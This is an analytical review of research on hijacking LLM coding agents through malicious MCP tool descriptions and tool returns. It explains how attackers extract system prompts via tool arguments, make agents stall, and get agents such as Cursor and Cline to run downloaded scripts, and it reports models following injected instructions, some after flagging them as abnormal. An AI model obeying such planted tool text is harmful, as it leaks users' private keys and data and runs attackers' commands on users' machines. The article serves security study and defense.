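# Tool Invocation Prompt (TIP) Hijacking of LLM Agents

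## How agents call tools, and what the attacker is assumed to control

Tool invocation prompt (TIP) hijacking is an attack on AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a task by calling software tools that read files, search the web or run commands. The model's only information about its tools is text, and the part of its prompt called the TIP describes each tool and the format for calling it. An attacker who can write into the TIP can change what the agent does with its tools, which may cause the agent to stall or to run the attacker's commands on its user's computer.

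Liu et al. (September 2025), a group from Fudan University and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), coined the term TIP in *Exploit Tool Invocation Prompt for Tool Behavior Hijacking in LLM-Based Agentic System*. Their method, the TIP Exploitation Workflow (TEW), is to steal the agent's prompt, analyse it for weaknesses, then hijack the tool calls. In 2026 the group rewrote the paper under a new first author and title, as Xie et al. (2026), *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective*. Xie et al. drop the terms TIP and TEW and call their method for extracting prompts ToolLeak. They also leave out two parts of the 2025 version, the tests on a general chat client, Cherry Studio, and a denial-of-service attack that makes an agent stall. The revision covers older and newer releases of six coding agents (Cursor, Claude Code, Copilot, Windsurf, Cline and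 Trae). The only evidence cited here for its acceptance is the HKUST publications page of Dongdong She, the corresponding author, which lists it at ISSTA 2026, a software-testing symposium scheduled for 3 to 9 October in Oakland, California.

### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a user asks Cline, a coding agent that works inside a code editor, why a project's tests fail. Cline's software first assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the user's question and a list of tools, with a description of what each tool does and which arguments it takes. The model cannot run anything itself, so it replies with text in a fixed format that names the command tool and fills in its arguments, including the command to run. Cline's software parses this text, decides whether it needs the user's permission, and runs the command. It then adds the output, called the tool return, to the prompt and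 sends the longer prompt to the model for the next step. This repeats until the model writes an answer instead of another tool call.

Liu et al. treat the prompt at any step as four pieces of text joined together:

*P* = *S* + *U* + *A* + *C*

Here *S* is the system part, which holds the developer's standing instructions; *U* is the user's request; *A* is the assistant part, which holds the model's earlier output, including past tool calls; and *C* is the contextual part, which holds material that the software adds along the way. The TIP is everything in the prompt that concerns tool use, so it spans several of these parts. Tool descriptions, call formats and safety rules are mostly in *S*, while tool returns accumulate in *C*. Cline and Windsurf write tool descriptions into the system prompt itself, whereas Cursor, Claude Code, Copilot and Trae send them in a separate field of the request,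 but the model receives them either way. A model can be trained to give some parts more weight than others, but no hard barrier prevents a sentence in one tool's description from affecting how the model uses a different tool.

Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, compared what models returned with what four agent programs (Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline) then executed, and found that the programs did very little independent checking. In one test, Li and Gao removed a tool but left it in the conversation history. Models sometimes called the missing tool anyway, and none of the four programs checked that it still existed before trying to run it.

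Cline's command tool relies on the model even to decide which commands need the user's consent. According to Cline's *Auto Approve* page, the agent has no fixed list of permitted commands. Instead, the model fills in a field, `requires_approval`, for each command. Listing files commonly counts as safe, while deleting files or installing a package commonly needs approval, though the page offers these as "examples, not guarantees". If users have switched on automatic approval of safe commands, Cline runs anything the model has marked safe without asking them. (Cline's developers advise leaving automatic approval off for commands and external tools until there is a specific reason to use it.) For those users, the safety decision is an argument that the model writes after reading a prompt to which outsiders may have contributed. An attacker can therefore get a harmful command through without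 breaking the permission check, by adding text that leads the model to mark the command as safe.

### Tools written by strangers

Text from outsiders enters an agent's prompt mainly through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting agents to external tools. A developer packages one or more tools as an MCP server, a small program that runs on the user's own machine or on the internet. When a user adds the server to an agent, the agent's software fetches each tool's name, description and arguments and adds them to the tool list in the model's prompt. A tool written once works with any agent that supports the standard, but text written by an outsider then appears in the prompt alongside the instructions of the agent's own developer.

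Security researchers were already calling the general problem indirect prompt injection before MCP existed. Hostile instructions reach a model through material it processes, such as a web page or an email, rather than through anything its user typed. The attack works because instructions and data both arrive as text, and a model may act on either. Simon Willison, a programmer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, applied the point to MCP in April 2025, writing that language models "will trust anything that can send them convincing sounding tokens". He compared the agent to a confused deputy, the security term for a program tricked into using its legitimate powers for someone who lacks them.

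Tool poisoning is a form of indirect prompt injection that hides the instructions in a tool description. Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer of the security company Invariant Labs introduced the term in *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025). They built a tool that added two numbers and gave it an extra text argument with no obvious purpose. In the tool's description, they instructed the model to first read two files, one with the user's server settings and one with a private login key, and to pass their contents in the extra argument. When they connected the tool to Cursor and asked for a sum, Cursor's agent read both files and sent their contents to the tool's server. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog did not show the full arguments, so the key never appeared on screen.

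Beurer-Kellner and Fischer's second experiment is closer to hijacking in the later sense. They connected a trusted email tool alongside a malicious one whose description stated that all email had to go to a particular address. The agent then sent the user's messages to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient. It did this without ever calling the malicious tool, because the tool's description was already in the prompt.

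Both experiments were single demonstrations on one product. Li and Gao tested the idea more widely, on ten pairings of program and model, with five runs of each attack per pairing. Poisoned descriptions led the agent to misuse a built-in tool, such as its file reader, in 84% of runs on average. The attack failed only with GPT-4o; Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time. Gemini followed the instructions even after identifying them as abnormal in its displayed reasoning. Li and Gao also attacked through the tool's output, the other channel its owner controls. They made the tool fail deliberately and return an error message stating that a required argument was missing, which worked in 96% of runs. Five runs per pairing are too few to conclude much from the gap between 84% and 96%, and the models date from mid-2025. Still, the second result shows that an attacker can exploit an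 agent through a tool's output even when the tool's description is clean.

### What the attacker can and cannot touch

Liu et al. and Xie et al. share the core of their threat model. The attacker controls one external tool that the victim has connected to an agent, and writes both the tool's description and the output it returns. The attacker cannot alter the model, the agent's built-in tools or the user's request. The user makes an ordinary request and means no harm. The attacker can therefore cause damage only indirectly, by writing text that gets an uncorrupted model to misuse a tool it is allowed to use, above all the one that runs commands.

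An MCP server installed on the victim's own machine can already run code there, so its author could put the harmful code in the server and skip the language model. For local servers, hijacking therefore adds mostly concealment, because tool descriptions are plain prose, which Li and Gao note is not covered by static analysis (automatic inspection of program code). A remote server's code runs on the attacker's computer and has no direct access to the victim's, so the attacker relies on the agent to carry instructions across.

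The two versions differ in how the attacker learns what the victim's prompt looks like. The 2025 version also allows the attacker to query the agent, and does not clearly separate the attacker's copy of the product from the victim's. This assumption is too loose, because someone who could type requests into the victim's agent could often just ask it to run the command, and would hardly need a poisoned tool. The 2026 version splits the attack into two phases. In the first, the attacker installs the same product on their own computer, connects their own tool and extracts the hidden instructions. In the second, the attacker uses those instructions to write a tool description and a tool return aimed at other people's agents, without querying those agents.

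The attack assumes that the developer ships the same internal instructions to every user, so that the prompt an attacker extracts from their own copy in the first phase matches the one on the victim's machine in the second. This seems reasonable for commercial coding agents. An update could rename a tool or reword a rule between the two phases, but the attacker can install the update too and repeat the extraction.

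It is harder to decide what the threat model should assume about the user's attention. Li and Gao found that all four programs they examined ask the user to confirm each tool call by default, but also offer some form of automatic running. With automatic running on, a poisoned tool description can lead to damage with nobody watching. Otherwise, the attack needs a person to approve the call, possibly in a dialog that hides the information they need to judge it. A success rate measured under one setting is therefore weak evidence of the rate under the other.

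### Would a victim connect to such a tool?

Everything above assumes that the malicious tool is already in place. Xie et al. justify this assumption by noting that an attacker can upload a malicious server to a public registry that does little vetting, or quietly take over an existing entry that its owner has neglected. Their main evidence is Li and Gao's survey of 67,057 servers in six public registries, based on data collected in late June and early July 2025. The survey found 212 servers vulnerable to what Li and Gao call maintainer hijacking and 304 vulnerable to redirection hijacking.

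Both kinds of takeover exploit the fact that four of the six registries store links instead of code. More than 99% of those links lead to GitHub, the code-hosting site. If a developer deletes their GitHub account, the link goes dead but the registry entry stays up, and after 90 days anyone may register the old account name. Li and Gao found 1,379 dead links and judged that 212 of them pointed to account names available for registration. An attacker who registered one could recreate the missing server at its original address. Redirection hijacking starts when a developer renames an account. GitHub forwards visitors from the old address to the new one until somebody registers the old name and creates a project there. The forwarding then stops, and the registry's link leads to the new owner's project. Until that happens the link still works, which arguably makes these entries better targets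 than those with dead links.

All 516 cases come from the four index-style registries, which list 52,539 servers, so they make up about 1% of entries. The same project can also appear in more than one registry. More importantly, these servers could be hijacked, but Li and Gao did not report that anyone had hijacked them. They also did not measure how many people install from such entries, and a server whose link has been dead for months may have few prospective users left.

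Li and Gao's other findings support the first route or reveal additional ones. On one registry, mcp.so, nine of 5,659 published configuration examples contained a developer's GitHub access token, and five of the tokens still worked in July 2025. A working token could let an attacker edit the genuine server. On npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages, they found 408 groups of MCP packages whose names differed only by an added prefix or suffix. In 80.6% of these groups, the packages belonged to different developers. This doesn't prove ill intent, but it shows how easily a malicious package with a similar name could go unnoticed.

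Li and Gao found little evidence of actual attacks. They searched the four indexes for suspicious tool descriptions and found 18 servers, most of them proofs of concept, including one built to teach people about vulnerable servers. Their filter matched telltale phrases and attention-grabbing labels, so it would have missed a more carefully worded description. It also could not have caught an attack whose instructions are in the tool return, since a return does not exist until somebody calls the tool. The low count is therefore weak evidence of safety, though it is not evidence of a widespread problem either. The survey as a whole shows that an attacker could get a tool in front of users much better than it shows that users are connecting to hostile tools.

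Inspecting a server before installing it gives a user limited protection, because the server can change its tool descriptions after the user has approved them. Invariant Labs warned of this trick, known as a rug pull, in 2025. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined an August 2026 snapshot of the public MCP registry, with 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. Among servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed what they advertised between versions, and 40.6% had done so silently. In addition, 4.2% had moved their remote endpoint, the internet address that answers the agent's calls, to a different host while keeping the same identity in the registry. Most of these changes are presumably routine maintenance. But MCP doesn't notify an installed agent when an endpoint moves, so neither the agent nor its user can easily tell whether the developer has switched hosting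 companies or the server has changed owners.

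## Extracting the agent's hidden instructions

An attacker can misuse an agent's built-in tools more easily by knowing their names and the model's rules for using them. This information is in the agent's system prompt, which most makers of coding agents do not publish, so both versions of the attack begin by getting the agent to reveal the prompt.

### From the 2025 method to ToolLeak

For the 2025 version, the researchers connected a fake calculator to the agent. The calculator took three numbers and a free-text note. In its description, the researchers told the model to copy everything it had received into the note and warned of severe consequences if anything was missing. The attacker sends a request that triggers the calculator, reads the output, then rewrites the description and tries again until the output passes a chosen threshold. Rate limits cap the number of queries.

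ToolLeak, the 2026 replacement, still uses a free-text argument, so it is closer to the earlier method than its new name suggests. Xie et al. mainly add an explanation of why the method works. A model often refuses a direct request for its system prompt, but when it prepares a tool call, it fills in each argument as the tool's definition specifies. If the definition says that one argument should hold the model's current instructions, the model may copy them in as a routine part of the call. A plausible explanation is that developers have trained models to refuse more thoroughly in conversation than in tool calls. The attacker's typed request only has to give the agent a reason to use the tool, and need not mention the prompt. The attacker can then read the text in the preview that the agent displays before the call, or on the MCP server that receives it.

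For the leak to happen, five conditions must hold at once:

1. The agent accepts tools from outsiders.
2. The hidden instructions are in the same context that the model reads when it writes a tool call.
3. The outsider's tool has an argument that asks for those instructions.
4. The model fills in the argument instead of refusing.
5. The agent's software passes the argument on without checking it for confidential text.

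The easiest defense is probably to check the arguments an agent sends to outside tools. The developer has the exact text of the system prompt, so the software could compare each argument with it and block close matches. It would need to do this before showing the preview, since the attacker can read that too. A paraphrase might still get through. The other conditions for the attack are harder to remove. The developer can hardly give up outside tools, and the model needs its instructions in context to follow them. Training the model to refuse would help, but it wouldn't guarantee refusal.

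Pearcy (2025) had found this kind of leak before either version of the paper appeared. In *Exploiting MCP Tool Parameters*, a post for the security company HiddenLayer, Pearcy added an unused argument to a simple addition tool in Claude's desktop app. Giving the argument a name that referred to the system prompt was enough to extract the whole prompt. The result closely resembled versions that were already public but included some unpublished changes, so the model probably didn't invent it. With other argument names, Pearcy obtained the user's conversation history and the inputs and outputs of earlier tool calls. A malicious tool connected to a victim's agent could therefore use the same weakness to steal private data, which is arguably worse than leaking a developer's instructions.

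Two weeks later, McCauley, Kan and Bonner (2025), in *Beyond MCP*, extracted Cursor's built-in prompt without using a real tool. They typed the definition of a non-existent function into the chat and told the model to call it. This worked with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Since the basic technique was already public, Xie et al.'s main contribution here is testing it systematically on several coding agents.

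Such tests are hard to score because a model may make up a system prompt. When researchers at the security company Tenable used tool arguments to ask models for their prompts in April 2025, the answers ranged from realistic text to complete invention. A model that doesn't know what belongs in an argument may write something that fits.

### The test on simulated agents

Measuring how much of a prompt an attack recovers requires the true prompt, which most products keep secret. Xie et al. therefore built imitations of all six agents, using prompts from a public GitHub repository of leaked prompts. They gave each prompt to five models: Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. They then ran ToolLeak and nine older methods ten times on each of the 30 combinations. Eight of the older methods are variations on a typed request, such as telling the model to ignore its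 previous instructions. The ninth, PLeak, uses a model on the attacker's own computer to search for a query that will make the target repeat its prompt.

The main score is semantic similarity. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. If *e* is the vector for the extracted text and *r* the vector for the reference prompt, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

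sim(*e*, *r*) = (*e* · *r*) / (‖*e*‖ ‖*r*‖)

Identical texts score 1. Xie et al. also report a normalised edit distance, which reflects the amount of editing needed to turn one text into the other, so a lower number means a closer match. The table gives averages over all five models. "Best older method" means whichever of the nine did best on that measure for that agent.

| Agent | Similarity, ToolLeak | Similarity, best older method | Edit distance, ToolLeak | Edit distance, best older method |
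|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | 0.958 | 0.600 | 0.528 | 0.688 |
| Cursor | 0.949 | 0.665 | 0.375 | 0.762 |
| Windsurf | 0.923 | 0.691 | 0.509 | 0.737 |
| Trae | 0.921 | 0.619 | 0.466 | 0.935 |
| Copilot | 0.898 | 0.617 | 0.512 | 0.920 |
| Claude Code | 0.891 | 0.552 | 0.647 | 0.655 |

ToolLeak is clearly ahead on similarity, but a score of 0.9 does not mean that it recovered 90% of the prompt. The typed requests averaged between about 0.46 and 0.69, even though they often produced only refusals or paraphrased fragments. ToolLeak's edit distances are less impressive, and on Claude Code it barely beat the best older method. Xie et al.'s conclusion that ToolLeak extracts nearly the entire prompt therefore seems too strong. They did find recognisable role definitions, safety rules and guidelines for using tools when they read the outputs. However, high similarity combined with a fairly large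 edit distance could also come from text that covers the right subjects while omitting or rewording a good deal of the prompt.

The reference prompts were themselves leaked, and nobody outside the companies can be sure that they are complete or current. The scores still measure how well each method recovered what was in the model's context, because Xie et al. gave each simulated agent exactly the text they later used to score it. But the simulated agents may not closely resemble the products. If a product's model had refused to reveal some passage, the leaked prompt would lack it, and the simulated agent might be easier to attack than the original. The simulated agents also left out the products' own software, because Xie et al. queried the models directly.

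The older methods were also fairly weak baselines. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) reports that existing extraction attacks become less effective as prompts get longer and more structured, and coding agents have long, structured prompts. None of the nine methods works through tool arguments. The comparison therefore supports the claim that tool arguments leak more than typed requests do, but it does not show whether ToolLeak improves on Pearcy's earlier work.

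### The test on real products

Xie et al. next tried the same ten methods on the products themselves, in 25 combinations of agent and model, all using the older releases in their study. They made ten attempts with each method and kept the one that leaked the most sentences of the prompt. Taking the best of ten is reasonable because an attacker working on their own copy has to succeed only once, but it hides how often an attempt succeeds and could favour a long answer that the model partly invented.

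Recall normally means the share of the true text that a method recovers. Without the true prompts, Xie et al. used a substitute, pseudo-recall, which compares each method with everything that all the methods together managed to extract from the same pairing:

pseudo-recall of method *m* = |*P*ₘ| / |*P*₁ ∪ *P*₂ ∪ … ∪ *P*₁₀|

Here *P*ₘ is the set of distinct sentences that method *m* extracted, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. Suppose ToolLeak extracts 90 sentences and a typed request extracts 20, 10 of which ToolLeak also found. If the other methods find nothing, the pool has 100 sentences, so ToolLeak scores 0.90 and the typed request 0.20. But if the real prompt has 400 sentences, ToolLeak has recovered less than a quarter of them. If the typed request had failed completely, ToolLeak would have scored 1.00 for the same 90 sentences. A score of 1.00 means only that no other method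 found anything ToolLeak missed, and Xie et al. advise readers to treat the measure as relative.

ToolLeak had the best score on 18 of the 25 pairings. The paper's abstract gives 19, which matches the number on which ToolLeak extracted anything. No method extracted anything on five pairings. An older method did better on the other two, both with Gemini 2.5 Pro, scoring 0.87 against ToolLeak's 0.13 on Copilot and 0.78 against 0.00 on Cursor. The two Copilot scores sum to 1.00, which suggests that the two methods' outputs shared almost no sentences. They may have reached different parts of the prompt, or at least one of them may have returned reworded or invented text.

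Four of the five pairings without any leak used GPT-5, and Xie et al. remark that GPT-5 resists ToolLeak. Yet ToolLeak scored 1.00 on Cline with GPT-5. That score could rest on a handful of sentences, which would make Cline a minor exception, but the simulated test also gives reason to doubt that the resistance comes from GPT-5 itself. ToolLeak's average similarity on the imitation of Cursor was 0.949 across five models. Since no model can score above 1, the lowest score must have been at least 5 × 0.949 − 4 = 0.745, which is higher than any older method's average on Cursor. So GPT-5 seems to have revealed a fair amount of Cursor's prompt in the simulation and none of it in the real product. The products' software or settings probably account for part of the difference. Cline is also the only one of the six products whose users supply their own access to the model. The others connect through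 the vendor's service, which may have added protections.

Cline is open source, so Xie et al. could have compared its extracted instructions with the code and calculated true recall for five of the 25 pairings. They used pseudo-recall instead, stating that real agents do not expose their true prompts. For closed products, another option is to compare separate extractions. *Just Ask* (2026) describes a system that extracts coding agents' prompts by questioning them, and tests whether a result is genuine by checking that separate extractions agree in substance.

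### Whether the hijack needs the stolen prompt

In both versions of their paper, Xie et al. call extraction a prerequisite for the later attacks. They use the extracted prompt to find the name of the agent's command tool, match their malicious text to the format of the agent's own instructions, and avoid phrases likely to trigger a refusal. The extracted prompts of Trae and Cline, for instance, restrict which commands the agent may run, while Cursor's has no comparable rule. Pearcy used extracted information similarly, on a smaller scale. A leaked tool list showed that Claude's app had a tool for writing files, so Pearcy changed the addition tool's description to make Claude write a file if the user declined the addition. Claude did so without asking for consent.

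These examples show that extraction is useful, but not that the attack depends on it. Xie et al. report no trials of their own attack without the extracted prompt. They tested generic attack texts adapted from three public benchmarks (AgentDojo, InjecAgent and MCPTox), which almost always failed. But those texts were worded differently and relied on the tool description alone, so we can't tell from their failure how much the extracted prompt contributed. The customisation also sounds modest. Xie et al. used one template for all six agents and changed the name of the target tool, some of the phrasing and minor formatting for each. The victim's model already has the names of its tools in its prompt, so it might well understand a plain description of the one the attacker wants. Invariant Labs' poisoned calculator got Cursor's agent to read private files without anyone first stealing Cursor's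 prompt.

Even if the attacker needs the prompt, they may not need ToolLeak to get it. Cline's prompt is in its public code, and the repository that Xie et al. used for their simulations had prompts for all six agents. According to Augment Code, which has its own coding product, the repository covers more than 25 AI products and 142,000 GitHub users have starred it. Published prompts can go out of date, so a fresh extraction still has some value. But blocking ToolLeak would at most make the attacker's preparation less convenient, and a developer who relies on a secret prompt to prevent hijacking is probably relying on one that many people have already read.

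## Hijacking tool calls to stall the agent or run commands

An attacker who has extracted an agent's prompt can search it for places where text from an outsider could change a tool call. In this second step of TEW, Liu et al. combine the tool descriptions and call format from the extracted prompt with the tool returns they see while the agent runs. They identify two weaknesses.

An agent's software accepts a tool call only in an exact format. If the model writes a wrong tag, misplaces a delimiter or gives an argument of the wrong type, the parser may not recognise the call, in which case the tool doesn't run. The model also reads the description of every connected tool before it starts on the user's request, and uses these descriptions to decide whether to call a tool first. An attacker can therefore describe a tool as a required part of setup, and the model may call it regardless of what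 the user asked for.

Both weaknesses come from features that agents need. The software needs a strict format to run commands reliably, and the model can't choose a tool without reading about it. But agents also do little to check incoming text. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that frameworks insert tool descriptions, argument descriptions and tool returns into the model's context word for word, without validation.

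In the third step, the attacker either exploits the strict format to cause a denial of service (DoS) or exploits the early reading of descriptions to achieve remote code execution (RCE).

### Stalling the agent

To cause DoS, the attacker edits a tool description to include instructions that contradict the agent's real call format. The model then writes calls that the parser cannot read, so the agent cannot use its tools even if the tools themselves work. Liu et al. tested this by asking each agent how to get from one grid point to another, with a navigation tool available to work out the answer. They aimed to stop the agent from answering correctly.

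The detailed example is Cline running Gemini 2.5 Pro. Cline stayed stalled until the user removed the malicious description, because the description was in the system prompt, which Cline resends to the model at every step. Cline can report a failed call and let the model retry, but the model gets the same malicious instructions and is likely to repeat the mistake. The failed calls also stay in the conversation, where they may act as further examples of the wrong format. A new task would probably fail too, because Cline would load the same descriptions.

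Success depended heavily on the model. On Cline, the attack worked in all ten attempts with Grok 3, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, and in none with Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Claude Sonnet 4. On Copilot, it worked every time with Claude Sonnet 4 and never with GPT-5. Liu et al. suggest that Sonnet 4's stricter structured output made parsing failures in Copilot worse, but this is a guess. They also think Trae resisted the attack completely because rules in its system prompt keep the model to the correct format. Trae's software might instead be better at tolerating or repairing malformed calls, and the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

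### Running the attacker's command

RCE is harder to achieve, because the model has to write a valid call to the agent's command tool with the attacker's command in it. Liu et al. try two ways of getting it to do so. Let *D* be the malicious tool's ordinary description, *R* its ordinary return and *x* the harmful instruction, with ‖ meaning "followed by". RCE-1 changes only the description:

*D*′ = *D* ‖ *x*

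The model reads *x* while planning. If it complies, it calls the command tool directly and may never call the malicious tool.

RCE-2 uses both of the channels that the attacker controls:

*D*′ = *D* ‖ *m* and *R*′ = *R* ‖ *x*

Here *m* is text that gets the model to call the malicious tool. The tool then returns *x*, which presents the attacker's command as the next step of a task the model has already begun. If the model accepts this, it calls the command tool.

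Liu et al. demonstrate RCE-2 on Cursor with GPT-5. They connected a tool disguised as a workspace manager, whose description gave a two-step setup procedure. The user then asked Cursor to write a maze game, a harmless request that had nothing to do with the workspace manager. GPT-5 called the workspace manager before starting the game, and the tool's output indicated that setup was incomplete. GPT-5 then called Cursor's built-in command tool to run the attacker's command, which would download and execute a script from the internet.

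The Cursor example doesn't quite match the definition of RCE-2. By definition, the description only gets the agent to call the tool, and the harmful instruction first appears in the return. In the Cursor example, the description already contained the command, and the return repeated it. A scanner that reads only descriptions could therefore catch the version used on Cursor, but would have much less to find in the version that Liu et al. define. The example also doesn't show whether RCE-2 works because the instruction is in a better place or because it is given twice.

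### The September 2025 results

For both kinds of RCE, Liu et al. asked each agent to write a maze game. They made ten attempts by hand for each combination of product, model and attack. The table gives each product's best success rate across the models tested, so 1.0 means the attack worked in all ten attempts with at least one model.

| Product | Models tested | DoS | RCE-1 | RCE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
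| Cherry Studio | 6 | 1.0 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Cline | 6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Cursor | 6 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Trae | 5 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Windsurf | 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Copilot | 4 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Claude Code | 1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

DoS therefore worked on six of the seven products, RCE-1 on five, and RCE-2 on six. Neither kind of RCE worked on Cherry Studio, because it is a chat client with no tool for running commands.

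These rates no longer apply to current products. The vendors have since released new versions and models, and Xie et al. measured far lower rates on the 2026 releases of Cursor and Claude Code. The older rates are now mainly useful for comparing the attacks with each other.

RCE-2 is clearly stronger on that comparison. RCE-1 worked at least once on only six of the 25 pairings of coding agent and model, and its success rate was above 0.3 on only three. With Claude Sonnet 4 on Claude Code, RCE-1 never worked, while RCE-2 succeeded in nine attempts out of ten, even though Claude Code had a second model inspect the command. With GPT-5 on Cursor, the success rate was also 0.0 for RCE-1 and 0.9 for RCE-2.

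The results are less clear on whether the client program or the model matters more. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) concludes that the client program does, because the same model gave different security outcomes in different programs. Liu et al.'s figures partly fit this conclusion. With GPT-5, RCE-2's success rate ranged from 0.0 on Cline to 0.9 on Cursor. But results also varied widely between models on the same program. On Cursor, RCE-2 worked in two of ten attempts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and in all ten with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.

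Liu et al. attribute that last difference to Sonnet 4 being better at complex tasks, including the attacker's, and GPT-5's generally lower rates to stronger safety training. Both explanations may be right, but together they could account for almost any result, because a newer model is usually both more capable and more heavily trained to refuse.

### Why the tool return might be more persuasive

The researchers give two reasons why a harmful instruction works better in a tool return than in a tool description. The return comes last in the context, just before the model decides what to do next. Tool returns also mix data with next steps, so the model can't cleanly separate the result it asked for from instructions it should ignore. For example, an ordinary tool might return an error with advice on how to fix it, and a good agent should usually follow that advice.

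Both reasons are plausible, but neither version of the paper tests them as causes. A return differs from a description in several ways at once. By the time the model reads the return, it has already carried out the first step of the false setup, which may make the second step look routine. In the Cursor example, it has also seen the instruction before, and Liu et al. partly attribute GPT-5's compliance to repetition. To separate these effects, the researchers could have put the same text at the end of the context without a preceding tool call, or added a long stretch of harmless text after it.

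Length is probably not the main reason RCE-2 works better than RCE-1. On Cline with Claude models, the RCE-2 description was more than three times as long, at 3,889 tokens (short chunks of text) against 1,140. But on Windsurf with Claude, the descriptions were nearly the same length, at 1,189 tokens for RCE-2 and 1,140 for RCE-1, though RCE-2 had another 353 tokens in the tool's return. RCE-2 still worked in six out of ten attempts on Windsurf with Claude Sonnet 4, while RCE-1 worked in none.

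Xie et al. made the comparison somewhat fairer by defining RCE-1 as the full content of the two-channel attack merged into one description. They conclude that using both channels beats any single-channel design, but all their single-channel attacks used the description. They did not test an attack through the tool return alone, with a benign description and a user who had an ordinary reason to call the tool. Such an attack might do nearly as well as RCE-2 whenever the user's request needs the tool, since Li and Gao's fake error messages, which came through a tool's output, nearly always worked. The malicious description would then mainly extend the attack to requests unrelated to the tool, such as the maze game.

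The same gap affects the comparison with earlier attacks. On the older releases, the template that Xie et al. adapted from the AgentDojo benchmark failed on all 25 pairings. But they put it in the tool description, whereas AgentDojo's attacks normally appear in the data that tools return. *MCP-ITP* (2026) notes that success rates for earlier injection methods fall steeply when attackers move them from tool results to descriptions. The 25 failures therefore show that this template does badly in a description, but not that earlier methods do badly in general.

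Descriptions can work well for other purposes. Li and Gao usually succeeded when they used one to make an agent misuse a built-in tool such as its file reader. RCE-1 probably did poorly because its action was much more suspicious. Downloading a script from an unknown address and running it is a well-known danger sign, whereas coding agents read files constantly.

### How much weight the rates can bear

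Xie et al. report results for the older releases again, with some additional models. RCE-2 succeeded on all 25 pairings, at rates from 0.2 to 1.0, with an average of 0.73. RCE-1 had a success rate of zero on 18 of the pairings and averaged 0.10 across all 25.

Much of this apparent replication probably isn't new data. For Cursor, Trae, Windsurf and Copilot, 13 agent-model pairings appear in both versions of the paper, and the RCE-2 rate is identical in all 13, including middling values such as 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Ten fresh attempts on each pairing would almost never reproduce every number. Xie et al. most likely carried these results over and ran new trials mainly for the added models. The rate did change for Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, from 0.9 to 0.6.

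A change of that size could easily be chance. An attack that works 26% of the time has about a one in twenty chance of failing in all ten attempts, so a product with a rate of 0.0 may not be immune. Liu et al. also write that the exact prompts were not fixed, so the ten attempts may not have repeated the same test. The difference between RCE-1 and RCE-2 is too large and consistent for these problems to explain, but gaps of 0.1 or 0.2 are little basis for ranking products.

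Xie et al. counted an RCE attempt as successful if the agent called its command tool with the intended command. This shows that the attacker controlled the model's choice of action, but the command could still do no damage if the user rejected it in a confirmation dialog or the operating system or network blocked it. Xie et al. acknowledge the operating system and network limits, and they list automatic approval among the settings that could have affected their results. An RCE-2 rate of 1.0 therefore doesn't mean that every attempt would have compromised a user's computer.

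Parts of the 2025 paper's reporting are also careless. Liu et al. mark RCE-1 as "consistently observed" on Cursor, although its best rate there was two out of ten, with Grok 4, and it never worked with the other five models. They also list average token counts per successful RCE-1 attempt for pairings where RCE-1 never succeeded, including 2,264 tokens for Claude Code and 1,032 for Cline with GPT-5. Cursor, Trae and Copilot have the same RCE-1 token count for each model vendor they share, so these figures are probably the length of the attack text rather than measurements from successful attempts. The main finding still holds, but the individual rates are more trustworthy than the summary ticks.

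Independent work supports at least the concern about Cursor. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) tested tool poisoning on seven MCP clients and found Cursor highly susceptible, including to attacks in which one tool's description affects the use of another. Claude Desktop had strong guardrails.

### Hijacking without an obviously malicious instruction

A tool description can redirect an agent without mentioning a dangerous command. In *Les Dissonances* (2026), Li, Cui and colleagues studied tools that get into an agent's workflow because their descriptions present them as useful to another tool. One target was a financial news tool that takes a stock ticker, such as AAPL, instead of a company name. The researchers added a second tool, described as converting names into tickers, and agents called it first, even when the model could have supplied the ticker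 itself. Such a tool can collect the information passed to it, or change the ticker so that the user gets news about the wrong company. Other malicious tools ran after their target and altered its results.

The researchers automated the attack and ran it against 66 real tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex, two frameworks for building agents. They hijacked 50 of the tools (about 75%), collected data in 48 cases and falsified data in 45. This is a lenient count, because it includes any tool for which one round out of five succeeded. But among the hijacked tools in each framework, the median success rate was 100% when the malicious tool ran before its target, and 60% or 80% when it ran afterwards.

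*Les Dissonances* mainly supports the first half of RCE-2: getting a model to call an unnecessary tool seems fairly easy if the tool's stated purpose fits the task. It doesn't show that the model will then run a command, because Li, Cui and colleagues tested only stealing and falsifying data. As in Liu et al.'s comparison of Claude models, the more capable models were easier to hijack. When the malicious tool ran first, the hijack rate was 75.2% for GPT-4o, 57.9% for GPT-OSS 120B and 25.9% for Llama 4 Scout, which often failed to understand how the tools depended on each other. This comparison covers only three models, and it may exaggerate GPT-4o's weakness because the researchers used GPT-4o to generate the malicious tools.

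Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Takedown*, looked more closely at the software that receives the tool call in eight widely used coding agents, which they kept anonymous while the vendors dealt with their reports. An agent can use the model provider's tool-calling interface, which reads the model's output and passes on a structured request, or its developers can define their own text format and write the parser themselves. Lee and colleagues prefer the provider's interface for security because it can reject calls to tools that the agent has not made available.

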